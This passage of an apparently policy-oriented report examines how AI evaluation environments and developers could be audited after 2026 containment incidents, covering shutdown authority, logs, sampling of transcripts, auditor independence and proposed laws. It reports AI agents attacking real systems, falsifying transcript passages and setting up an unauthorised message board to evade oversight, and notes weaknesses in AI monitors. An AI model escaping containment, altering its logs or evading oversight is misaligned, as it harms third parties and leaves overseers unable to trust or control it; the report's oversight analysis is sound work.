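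Noticing a problem is of little use if nobody present has the authority to stop the test. The auditor should ask who has that authority at night and at weekends, and whether a contractor must consult its customer first. AISI's runs began going wrong on a Saturday. The Australian guidance recommends testing emergency shutdown procedures in advance. METR's software has one command that ends a run gracefully and another that tears it down immediately. Because "isolation bounds where the agent can go, not what it does," METR also recommends that a person approve the agent's actions as they happen in high-risk runs.

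A test should also stop if its monitoring fails. The US practices call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering as well as misbehaviour by the agent. Without such a rule, a test could continue for hours with nobody able to observe it.

### Logs and custody of what the test produces

An auditor needs to know which events the logs cover, how long the evaluator keeps them and whether the agent can alter them. The falsified passages in OpenAI's transcripts show that alteration is a practical concern. Inspect, AISI's evaluation software, runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. A log kept outside the sandbox is harder for an agent to reach, although AISI is considering the possibility that future agents will try. Network logs from a separate machine offer another check, because if they show traffic that is missing from the transcript, one of the two records is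 wrong.

Auditors also can't examine logs that the evaluator has deleted. ComplexDiscovery points out that the most complete account of an incident may be in data that an organisation neither keeps routinely nor looks at. The US practices recommend preserving the model's weights and the test environment as far as an investigation requires, since logs alone may not be enough to reproduce what happened.

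Last, the audit examines custody of the transcripts, vulnerabilities, exploits and agent set-ups that remain after the test. For each, the auditor should be able to find out where it is stored, who has opened or copied it, and when the evaluator must delete it or disclose it so that the flaw can be fixed. Published guidance covers networks in more detail than custody, although the US agencies single out channels through which someone could copy model weights or run a model without monitoring.

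An auditor can check custody without being exposed to dangerous material, by inspecting the register of exploits and the storage access records instead of the exploits themselves. The auditor could read the transcripts under supervision on the evaluator's premises, which would avoid making another copy.

### How the audit would have fared in 2026

Misconfiguration is the easiest failure to catch. At Irregular, an auditor could have discovered that an affected environment was online by attempting one connection from inside it, without understanding the models or reading a transcript. The main risk is that the auditor would have checked a different environment, because a contractor may run many and change them often.

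AISI's open connection is a harder case because the network matched its description, so comparing the two would not have revealed the problem. An auditor also has to ask why the connection is necessary and what limits the danger. AISI had reasons for the connection but little to limit the danger. It has said that it judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. An auditor who asked when AISI had last assessed the risk would have found this weakness.

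The software developer Simon Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI ran the agents without network restrictions. Since AISI had also switched off the filters, he found it entirely unsurprising that the agents attacked real targets. His criticism of this test is fair, but it doesn't follow that every evaluation must be offline. An evaluator can often supply the necessary tools from an internal copy or allow connections to a few named sites. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests. With support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, it was able to resume most of its evaluation work by 1 October.

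An audit might well have missed the zero-day that OpenAI's agents exploited. An auditor might have found the flaw first by attacking the package service, but nobody could count on that.

The audit could still have reduced the damage. The US practices advise operators to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently, so the auditor asks what happens once the package service fails. At OpenAI, stricter network separation or closer monitoring of the service might have stopped the agents even if nobody knew about the zero-day. A TechRadar article goes further and claims that the incident "would have unfolded very differently with a properly configured sandbox", which is plausible but hard to verify from outside.

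### How many transcripts an auditor would have to read

Reading a random sample of transcripts from a large archive of past tests is a poor way for an auditor to find containment failures when they are rare, as the 2026 figures show.

Suppose that an archive contains N runs, of which K reached real systems, and the auditor reads n transcripts chosen at random. For each affected run, the chance that the auditor does not choose it is 1 − n/N. When the archive is large, the chance of missing all K of them is therefore about (1 − n/N)^K, and the chance of including at least one is

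1 − (1 − n/N)^K.

Anthropic's July review found 6 affected runs among 141,006. An auditor reading transcripts at random would need to read about 15,400 for a 50% chance of finding at least one affected run, and about 55,400, or 39% of the archive, for a 95% chance. At ten minutes per transcript, the larger sample would take one person about five years of full-time work.

AISI's archive was much smaller and its problem much more common, affecting 10 of 122 runs. The exact formula is better for such a small archive because it accounts for each chosen transcript leaving fewer to choose from. A random sample of ten transcripts has about a 59% chance of including at least one affected run.

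| Runs in the archive | Affected runs | Transcripts read at random | Chance of including an affected run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 141,006 | 6 | 1,000 | 4% |
| 141,006 | 6 | 15,400 | 50% |
| 141,006 | 6 | 55,400 | 95% |
| 122 | 10 | 10 | 59% |
| 122 | 10 | 31 | 95% |

These figures overstate how well sampling works. They are accurate only if the reader recognises an affected run, which is hard when an attack on a real site looks like the attacks the model was supposed to carry out. Finding one incident also doesn't reveal the others. Four of Anthropic's six affected runs belonged to the same incident, and the other two incidents had one run each, so even a sample of 55,400 runs would have had only about a 13% chance of including all three incidents. No sample could have found the fourth incident, because it was in a set of transcripts that the July review had missed.

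Reading configurations is far more efficient, because a fault in an environment affects every run that uses it, including runs in which the agent did nothing wrong. All 122 of AISI's runs had internet access, so the settings of any one run would have revealed the access. In a larger archive, the advantage depends on how many runs share the fault. If 1% of the runs were online by mistake, an auditor who checked the network settings of about 300 random runs would have a 95% chance of finding the problem. An auditor with a list of the different configurations in use could check each one instead of sampling.

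An auditor should therefore check the configuration before turning to transcripts. The configuration can show that an agent had a way out, but only transcripts and network logs show whether the agent used it. They are also the only evidence when an agent gets past a correctly configured barrier, as happened at OpenAI. It makes sense to select transcripts using specific criteria, such as signs of outside traffic, and to add a small random sample in case those criteria miss something.

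### A record of every run

Checking old configurations is only possible if somebody has kept them. A 2026 commentary in SC Media proposes that every evaluation should "leave a receipt", a dated record of the conditions under which it ran. The record would include:

- the version of the environment and its supporting software;
- the network access actually in force;
- the list of permitted targets;
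- the model and its safeguard settings;
- whether the run shared infrastructure with other customers; and
- a reference to the logs and other evidence that the evaluator has kept.

The commentary is addressed to companies that buy tests from contractors, and it would give them two rights in addition to the record. First, the contractor would have to notify a customer of any material fault in an environment used for the customer's tests, even if the fault was found during someone else's test. Ordinary contracts tend to require notice only when something happens to the customer's own data or in its own engagement. Second, the customer could ask the contractor to check all its past runs for the faulty configuration and report the result.

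Irregular's case shows why these rights are useful. If Irregular had kept a record of each run, it could have searched for the faulty configuration as soon as the problem was discovered and given every customer a list of affected runs. Instead, Anthropic had to search its own transcripts. SC Media notes that Irregular has since worked on documenting its set-ups, sharing forensic evidence and revalidating its environments. ComplexDiscovery observes that the terms of Irregular's contracts are not public, so what they required at the time is unknown.

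Such records would also help with flaws that were unknown at the time of a test. If the records identify the version of every permitted service, then when a zero-day is discovered in one of them, the auditor can look up which earlier tests were exposed to it and concentrate on their transcripts.

Under the proposal, a customer would learn only about its own runs, and contractors would have to notify it only of material faults in something those runs had used. These limits address concerns contractors may have about confidentiality and about having to report every trivial bug.

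A more serious weakness is that a record can repeat the contractor's mistaken beliefs. If Irregular had filled in the network access field from its own design documents, the record would have wrongly listed the machines as offline. The entry has to come from a measurement, such as an automatic attempt to connect at the start of each run. A per-run record makes an audit much cheaper but does not replace it, because the contractor produces the record and an outside auditor needs to check some of the entries against the machines themselves.

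### Keeping an audit current

A one-time audit describes an environment only as it was on the day of the visit, and evaluators change their environments constantly. An audit that had approved Irregular's systems in December 2025 might not have covered the machine that was online in January. A certificate could even do harm if it led customers to stop asking questions.

This is a good argument against relying on a certificate alone, but it applies less to checks that run before every test. At METR's strict level, a test cannot start if one of its controls is missing. The US practices recommend that operators confirm that the monitors, logs, allowlists and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents after an incident. An evaluator could do the same before every high-risk run. The auditor would then examine the automatic checks, for instance by introducing a harmless fault and seeing whether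 they prevent the test from starting.

Some changes would still require a new visit, such as a new permitted service, a move to another cloud provider, or a decision to open internet access. So would a near-miss, which the US agencies define as an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming an incident. The evaluator would have to report these to the auditor, so the arrangement depends partly on the evaluator's honesty, though the per-run records would make an unreported change easier to find.

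A new model should count as a change too, even when every machine stays the same. AISI had decided to allow internet access for weaker agents, and that access became dangerous without anyone changing the settings. An audit report should therefore name the models for which the auditor judged containment adequate, and the approval should lapse when the evaluator wants to test a substantially stronger model.

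## When an auditor counts as independent

Unless the law gives an auditor special powers, the auditor can check only what the operator allows. People who read an audit report therefore need to know how much control the audited organisation had over it. The word "independent" doesn't tell them, because an auditor can be independent in some of these respects and not in others:

- who pays the auditor, in money or in free services;
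- who sets the scope, meaning the dates, systems and questions the audit covers;
- what access the auditor has to machines, records and staff;
- who may remove information from the report;
- who may publish the findings; and
- whether the audited organisation can refuse the audit or end it.

An auditor who accepts no money can still miss the main problem if the company chose which dates to examine. Full access does little for the public if the auditor must keep the findings private. A company that can turn an auditor away can also bargain over the scope, the access and the redactions.

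### The investigation at OpenAI

The terms of the METR and Redwood investigation into the Hugging Face attack are unusually well documented, because OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe them in general terms. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models. METR can't pay salaries with credits, so they create less dependence on OpenAI than a fee would, but the investigators would have struggled to analyse the material without them.

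OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators answered seven agreed questions. The scope left out earlier incidents from training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The Indian Express, which carried a report by the New York Times, describes the scope as the single week of the attack. The agreed period was longer than that, but almost all the transcripts the investigators reviewed date from 7 July or later, so the description is fair in practice. (The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

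Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told the newspaper that the investigation had covered only a small part of what happened, "and arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether the company was fixing the problem. Redwood's own chief scientist had worked on the investigation, so Shlegeris had little reason to belittle it.

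On 28 July, the day before its staff first arrived at OpenAI, METR had published its view of what such an investigation needs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR proposed that companies keep a systematic log of cases in which agents defy their developers' or users' intentions, and that outsiders lead or closely review the investigation of the worst ones. Investigators would first establish what the agents did, under what conditions, and whether they deceived people or colluded. They would then look for the cause, for example in particular training runs, and assess whether the developer's planned remedies would address it.

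The August report does much more of the first task than the second. It describes the agents' conduct in great detail, but its scope excluded the earlier training incidents and the planned remedies, which bear on where the behaviour came from and whether it will return. METR had allowed for this in its proposal, acknowledging that a full investigation could take months and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

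OpenAI originally invited the team for two days. It asked them back on 5 August, after they raised questions about how it had compiled the data. It asked them back again on 15 August to examine a fuller set of transcripts, because they had reported gaps. They could read the logs only in OpenAI's offices.

By the end, the team had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning. At ten minutes each, three people would have needed 12 hours a day for all six days to read them, and the report calls the transcripts extremely long. The team therefore had AI agents do much of the reading, though it describes them as often unreliable. Wijk told the New York Times that this AI analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the reasoning of the agents under investigation. The models doing the analysis were similar to those that had carried out the attack.

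Ajeya Cotra said the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they understood the complex way the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. A report written after the original two days would probably have been wrong in important respects. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the visit, but the team depended on OpenAI agreeing to it.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the work. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and the team paraphrased some of the others. The public report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. This safeguard is useful because readers learn whether something significant is missing, even if they can't learn what it is.

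OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the authors changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. They acknowledge in a footnote that METR depends on good relationships with companies, and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns affected some of the wording and redactions, so the possibility of refusal influenced the report even though OpenAI did not refuse. The authors stand by their substantive conclusions.

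### Evaluators who work inside the company

METR and Redwood began a separate pilot at OpenAI on 21 July, the day the company announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The pilot tested the idea of embedded evaluators on OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher. The two researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff until 11 August. They worked on company devices that never left the premises, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site.

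The researchers found flaws and gave OpenAI a 61-page private report. The public received a broad summary on 22 October, and OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from it. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

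According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relays a CNBC report, the evaluators said they had not designed the pilot to give the public full transparency about the monitoring system. That is a reasonable choice for a study of security weaknesses, since a detailed public report could help an agent or an intruder avoid the monitors. As a result, the public learned far less from the pilot than from the investigation of the attack, even though the pilot gave the researchers deeper access to OpenAI's systems than most outsiders get.

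Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that both companies have since promised to go further and use embedded evaluators. Anthropic says its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe training, speak to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. An evaluator with that access could notice a problem that nobody thought to include in the scope.

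Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture does not meet that condition, because it already had a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership they announced in December 2025. If its report is unfavourable, Accenture could lose the evaluation contract and also damage this much wider relationship. Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for evaluators' funding, access and reporting are not settled, and it has been discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

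METR is one such non-profit, and in October Anthropic gave it employee-level access. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, who welcomed the arrangement but objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects a team that size would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and leave some things unreviewed. Anthropic had compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, and Krell pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, who rotate.

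Rotation matters because people who work beside the same colleagues for years may become reluctant to criticise them. The two arrangements also differ legally, since a bank can't remove its examiners, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access.

Reuters has reported, according to the Straits Times, that companies fear embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. This fear helps explain the escorts and the company devices. Such precautions need not compromise an audit if the evaluator can still reach the relevant evidence. Control over what the evaluator may say afterwards is a greater threat to independence.

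### Whether consent is enough

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argue that consent is the central weakness of the current system. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that they said in September 2026 that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the OpenAI incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". Hugging Face had analysed the attack on its own systems without needing OpenAI's permission, but it could not see inside OpenAI.

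They wrote that when a plane crashes, government investigators have legal authority to obtain evidence, preserve records and tell the public what happened. They want Congress to create a federal body with similar powers over serious AI incidents, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). It could compel companies to provide documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and work with outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, it would open an investigation only when an incident met clear criteria, and would investigate only that incident. The law could protect certain confidential information and give one agency priority, so that a company did not face several investigations at once.

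Companies often cite trade secrets to justify limiting outside access. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, told the New York Times that investigators get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property. She sees no reason why AI companies should be different. Her comparison shows that confidentiality is manageable, but an agency might still struggle to quickly find people able to interpret thousands of agent transcripts.

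Supporters of the voluntary approach can point to its speed. METR and Redwood were inside OpenAI eight days after the company's announcement and published their findings just over five weeks after the announcement. They also had evidence that nobody else outside the company had seen, including unredacted transcripts. Their report corrected OpenAI's first explanation of why the agents had attacked. Both OpenAI and the investigators say the collaboration set an important precedent.

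The investigators also stated the limits of their work, which helps keep readers from assuming that the report covers more than it does but doesn't fill the gaps. OpenAI's own 38-page report covers the whole two months of the incident in less depth. Wijk and colleagues did not see it before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their scope. The public mostly has to rely on OpenAI's account of the compromise of its own infrastructure, which Shlegeris considers probably the more important event.

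At a Senate hearing on the incident on 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, told a subcommittee that policymakers need "reliable, factual information" about what people have observed AI systems doing (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* that Painter urged companies and the federal government to tell the public more about capabilities, safeguards and incidents. Painter also warned that agents now do too much, too fast, for humans to supervise in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

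A company that lets outsiders read its transcripts can still choose which questions it answers in public. The subcommittee had wanted to question OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as well, but its chairman, Josh Hawley, said that Altman had declined the invitation (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

| | Investigation at OpenAI | Embedded pilot at OpenAI | Proposed federal investigator |
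|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | No fee; about $400,000 in free credits | METR says it accepts no funding from AI companies | Public money |
| Scope | OpenAI set the dates; the team answered seven questions | OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July | The incident that led to the investigation |
| Access | Six days on site; about 1,300 transcripts | Three weeks; code, documents and some staff | Documents, testimony and systems, under legal powers |
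| Redaction | OpenAI could redact; the report states whether anything important is missing | OpenAI could redact; the evaluators could not independently disclose this | The law would protect certain confidential information |
| Publication | 91-page public report | 61-page private report and a public summary | A public account of what happened |
| Could the company refuse? | Yes | Yes | No |

The case for compulsory powers is strongest after a serious incident, when the company has the most to hide and may face lawsuits. Voluntary access would still be useful then, because a government body might take months to begin work and could later hire the experts who already had access. But an investigator who arrives only after an incident can't replace routine audits. Nobody would have sent one to check Irregular's machines in December 2025, when there was no known incident. Reuters' *White House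 monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes a House bill that would instead require regular outside scrutiny, with auditors accredited by the Commerce Department.

### When the failed tester is a government body

Compulsory investigation relies on the government being separate from the organisation under investigation. It isn't separate when a government institute runs the test, as AISI did in July. AISI investigated itself and published the results, and the National Cyber Security Centre, which helped it improve its security, is also part of the UK government. AISI was frank about its mistakes, but it also decided what to include in the report.

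METR would be an obvious outside reviewer because it has the technical skill and had no part in running the test, but it lists AISI as a funder and a partner. Reviewing AISI would therefore create the conflict of interest that METR avoids with AI companies by refusing their funding. The size of AISI's grant matters because METR has many other donors and could probably survive losing a small grant. METR's policy is to disclose in its assessments any conflict of interest it can't remove, so it would need to disclose this one in a review of AISI.

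No such review appears in METR's *Updates*, which run to 5 November 2026. But the list is incomplete, because it omits the August report on OpenAI.

Anthropic and OpenAI, which developed the models, provide a partial check on AISI because each has published accounts of its own models' behaviour in the test. The developers would benefit from blaming AISI's set-up and AISI from blaming the models, so a point on which they agree is more credible than either side's word alone. Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 was very hard to divert from its attack, for example, went against its own interest. But none of these parties could demand the others' records.

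A better reviewer might be a public body outside AISI's department, with its own budget and a duty to report to Parliament. The NTSB is a precedent for one public body investigating another, since it examines crashes in which air traffic controllers employed by a different federal agency may have been at fault.

### Weaknesses of the evaluators themselves

Evaluators are scarce. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the organisation had been struggling to hire enough researchers. Money is not the main obstacle, since METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Employers compete for the same people, who move between organisations. Barnes used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Ryan Greenblatt, who joined the OpenAI investigation from Redwood,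 now appears on METR's staff list.

As a result, a few people do much of the outside reviewing. In 2026 METR tested Anthropic's internal monitoring, reviewed several of its risk reports and evaluated models from both Anthropic and OpenAI before release. By October it was also investigating Anthropic's cyber incidents, according to Tom's Guide. An error in METR's methods could affect what the public knows about more than one company.

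METR may also have to examine its own earlier work. On 26 June it published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Less than two weeks later, that model was among the agents in OpenAI's test, and METR then investigated their behaviour. An investigator in this position has some incentive not to find that its earlier evaluation missed something. Nothing suggests that this affected the August report, but financial auditors treat reviewing their own work as a conflict of interest, and AI evaluators should at least disclose it.

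Free model access makes an auditor dependent on a developer, though less obviously than a fee does. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, but it uses a large amount of free access for its evaluations, research and engineering. A developer that disliked a report could restrict that access, and METR might then be unable to do the work.

The free credits also contributed to a security failure. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a credential for access to public AI models in March 2026 and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because its evaluations normally involved large and erratic usage. It also wasn't paying for the credits, so there was no bill or spending limit to alert it to the theft.

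In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to advanced models repeatedly probed METR's public systems. During the same period, METR accidentally exposed a database of unpublished evaluation results, including some from sensitive models that should not have been there. An independent researcher reported the flaw. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it or obtained any private data. METR has since hired a head of security and separated its public applications from its internal systems.

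These incidents caused little known harm, but METR also holds credentials for unreleased models and models without their usual safeguards. An organisation that inspects others' evaluation environments should expect outside inspection of its own. METR says an initial scan of its evaluations found no evidence that an agent had hacked a third party.

METR showed its post about these incidents to several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes at their suggestion. Letting a company check a draft for errors and secrets is reasonable and need not give it control over the conclusions. In METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which assessed AI agents inside four developers, the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

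A commercial contractor can be independent of the developers it works for while its own test environments go unaudited. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes Irregular as a third-party evaluator, and it was separate from the developers whose models it tested. Each customer could believe it had bought outside scrutiny, but nobody outside Irregular was checking whether its machines were offline. Four developers had used Irregular, so its mistakes affected all of them.

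Using several contractors would make a shared fault less likely, and differences between their results might reveal errors. But every additional contractor would have transcripts, exploits and access to unrestricted models. It would probably be safer to use only a few contractors and have an outsider audit each one's environments. The auditor should not depend on the contractor or its customers for future business.

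### Grading what an audit can establish

Audits differ so much that readers learn very little from knowing only that one took place. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that promotes auditing of AI developers, has proposed a set of assurance levels to address this. A higher level is meant to give readers more reason for confidence, because the auditor had stronger evidence and relied less on the company's word.

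The available evidence limits what auditors can conclude about an environment, just as it limits what investigators can conclude about an incident. In METR's July proposal, its researchers say that to investigate an incident fully they would want complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models involved and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough work, they suggest removing parts of the training data and observing how the model changes.

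| Evidence available to the reviewer | What the reviewer can establish |
|---|---|
| Documents and answers that the company selects | What the company claims, and whether its claims are consistent |
| Complete transcripts, network settings and logs | What the agents did and which connections were open |
| Direct tests of the environment and the models | Whether the barriers work and whether the behaviour recurs |
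| Training data and experiments with it | Where the behaviour may have come from |

The right level of access depends on the audit's question. An auditor checking whether a machine is offline needs to test its connection but does not need the training data. Requiring the deepest access in every audit would waste scarce staff time and expose more sensitive material than necessary.

Access and openness should also have separate grades. OpenAI's embedded pilot would do well on access, since the researchers could read internal code, but poorly on openness, and a combined grade would hide that difference. Readers of the report on the Hugging Face attack at least learned whether OpenAI had removed anything important. METR and Redwood could not independently give the same assurance about the pilot, and they have said they expect more transparency in future evaluations.

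## Laws and bills that would make audits compulsory

No frontier AI law in force in the United States requires developers to undergo an outside audit. Illinois will require one from 2028, and a bill in Congress would require two different reviews of the largest companies. Whether such laws could prevent another containment failure depends on what they require auditors to examine. An auditor who examined only released models and company documents would not have noticed anything wrong with Irregular's machines.

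### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), under which the Commerce Department would accredit auditors. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the bill has six sponsors from both parties. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July and was still pending there on 9 September.

The bill applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, and it sets up two reviews. One is a yearly compliance audit, in which a third party checks whether the company has followed its own "frontier AI framework", the published document that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. This duty applies to "large" developers, which have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The auditor needs relevant expertise but no licence.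 Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

In the licensed assessment, an assessor judges whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. Only "very large" developers need this assessment, meaning those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period. The assessor must hold a Commerce Department licence as an independent verification organisation and must report at least every six months.

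The Foundation for American Innovation favours this division of labour in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. It argues that technical standards written into a statute would soon be out of date, whereas specialist assessors can change their methods as models change.

The FRONTIER Act would require assessors to judge whether a company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". It defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

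None of the 2026 incidents is known to have done damage on that scale. But the definition concerns foreseeable risk, so an assessor could still object to an attack agent that has its safeguards off and can reach the internet. The developer could reply that one badly configured test risks far less than $1 billion in damage.

### Whether the bill reaches the evaluation environment

The licensed assessment covers risks from a company's "internal use" of its models as well as from their release. The bill doesn't define internal use, but it probably includes testing an unfinished model. A developer might argue that such testing is development rather than use, but assessors must also take account of risks from development when they decide how often to report. OpenAI's test in July, which ran on its own research network, would probably have been within an assessor's remit.

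The developer would have to give the assessor access to systems and staff as well as records, so the assessor could test a sandbox's isolation directly. The assessor's report would have to disclose any material limit on scope or access, and it would go to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the assessor how it will correct any problems, and the assessor would have another seven to give an opinion on whether the response is adequate. Commerce could order an extra assessment at any time, including after a serious incident.

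Neither review specifically mentions sandboxes, network settings, test credentials or transcripts. The department could add them to the licensed assessment when it writes the minimum requirements. The compliance audit is more limited because it measures a company against its own promises. The bill requires a framework to address several topics, including protection of unreleased model weights and the response to incidents, but containment of test agents isn't one of them. A company that doesn't promise in its framework to keep cyber evaluations offline could run one online and still pass the audit.

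The bill leaves a bigger gap around contractors, because it binds companies that train frontier models and not firms such as Irregular that only test them. The compliance auditor must examine the developer's internal controls, including who among its contractors is responsible for carrying out the framework, but that is different from inspecting a contractor's machines. A developer can only give access to systems it controls, so a prudent one would write a right of inspection into its contracts. An assessor who could not inspect the contractor's environment could at least say so in the report.

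The bill does not cover government testers either, because AISI and CAISI do not train frontier models. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

A company that failed to commission a review could face penalties of up to $1 million for each day the violation continued, as could a very large company that refused its assessor access. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development or internal use as well as its release. In principle, such an order could stop a test. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that officials would be able to see a lot but act only on large events. That limit matters for environment audits, which are most valuable before an event becomes large.

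The bill also does little to create the office that would run the system. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes this criticism, and the bill's text supports it. The definition of the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security covers little more than who appoints the official. No section sets up or funds an office, although the Under Secretary must write several sets of rules within 180 days and then license and supervise the assessors.

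### Other bills in Congress

The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act in July, which deals with shutdowns rather than audits. According to Reuters, it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in a "loss-of-control scenario", when the model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend. This power might apply to an unreleased model, but somebody would have to notice the loss of control first. In July, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before OpenAI identified the agents as its own.

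The two House bills could also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make its own emergency orders the only way for a federal agency to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly referred to that section of the Act. Without such a reference, Homeland Security's new power might not cover the most dangerous cases.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has introduced a bill on companies that sell AI agents. It directs the Federal Trade Commission to create independent bodies to vet these vendors and assess their security practices, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*. These practices could include how a vendor tests its agents, but the bill focuses on products on sale. An evaluation contractor that sells no agents would probably not count as a vendor.

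Warner had separately proposed that developers submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing before release. At a July hearing, Senator Maria Cantwell called for federal agencies and national laboratories to lead such testing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. There are good reasons to involve government experts, but these proposals would also create more government evaluation environments, which none of the audit bills covers.

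The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would have NIST write standards for organisations that deploy AI agents, including standards for tamper-proof logs. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them. The bill does not require an audit, though an environment auditor could use the standards as criteria.

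Axios reports that AI bills have made little progress in this Congress. State law may therefore decide what happens in the next few years.

### Illinois: an annual audit from 2028

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in the summer of 2026. From 1 January 2028, it requires every frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor each year. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that neither California's nor New York's frontier law has this requirement.

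Illinois's audit requirement closely resembles the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit, with the same rules on financial interests and fees. Illinois goes further by requiring a company's framework to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI's agents got around oversight when they set up an unauthorised message board, so an auditor would have good reason to ask how the company supervises its internal tests.

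In other respects the Illinois law gives the auditor less access. It grants access to "materials" that are reasonably necessary but does not mention systems or staff, so a company could dispute whether an auditor is entitled to test a sandbox's connection.

The law also excludes government testers, because it binds a "person" who trains a frontier model and defines "person" as an individual or nongovernmental organisation. Contractors that do not train models have no duties of their own. Giving a contractor an unreleased model to evaluate does not count as deployment, so the developer does not have to publish the report that must accompany a new model when it does this.

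The Illinois General Assembly's bill sets small penalties for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. For the smallest company the bill covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. A company that went a year without commissioning the equivalent federal audit could owe up to $365 million under the FRONTIER Act.

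Congress could also displace the Illinois audit. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in several areas, including outside audits. It is unclear whether the Illinois audit requirement, which was enacted in 2026 but begins in 2028, would count as new. If it did, a federal bill passed in mid-2027 would delay the first compulsory audit by about six months, because the federal compliance audit would start a year after enactment.

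The pre-emption clause expressly covers audits of activities involved in a model's "evaluation", while the bill's audit duties are less explicit on this point. States could therefore lose the power to make developers open their evaluation environments to auditors, even if federal rules never required this. The clause protects only developers, defined as companies that build, train or own models, so a state could apparently still require audits of contractors that only test models.

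### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

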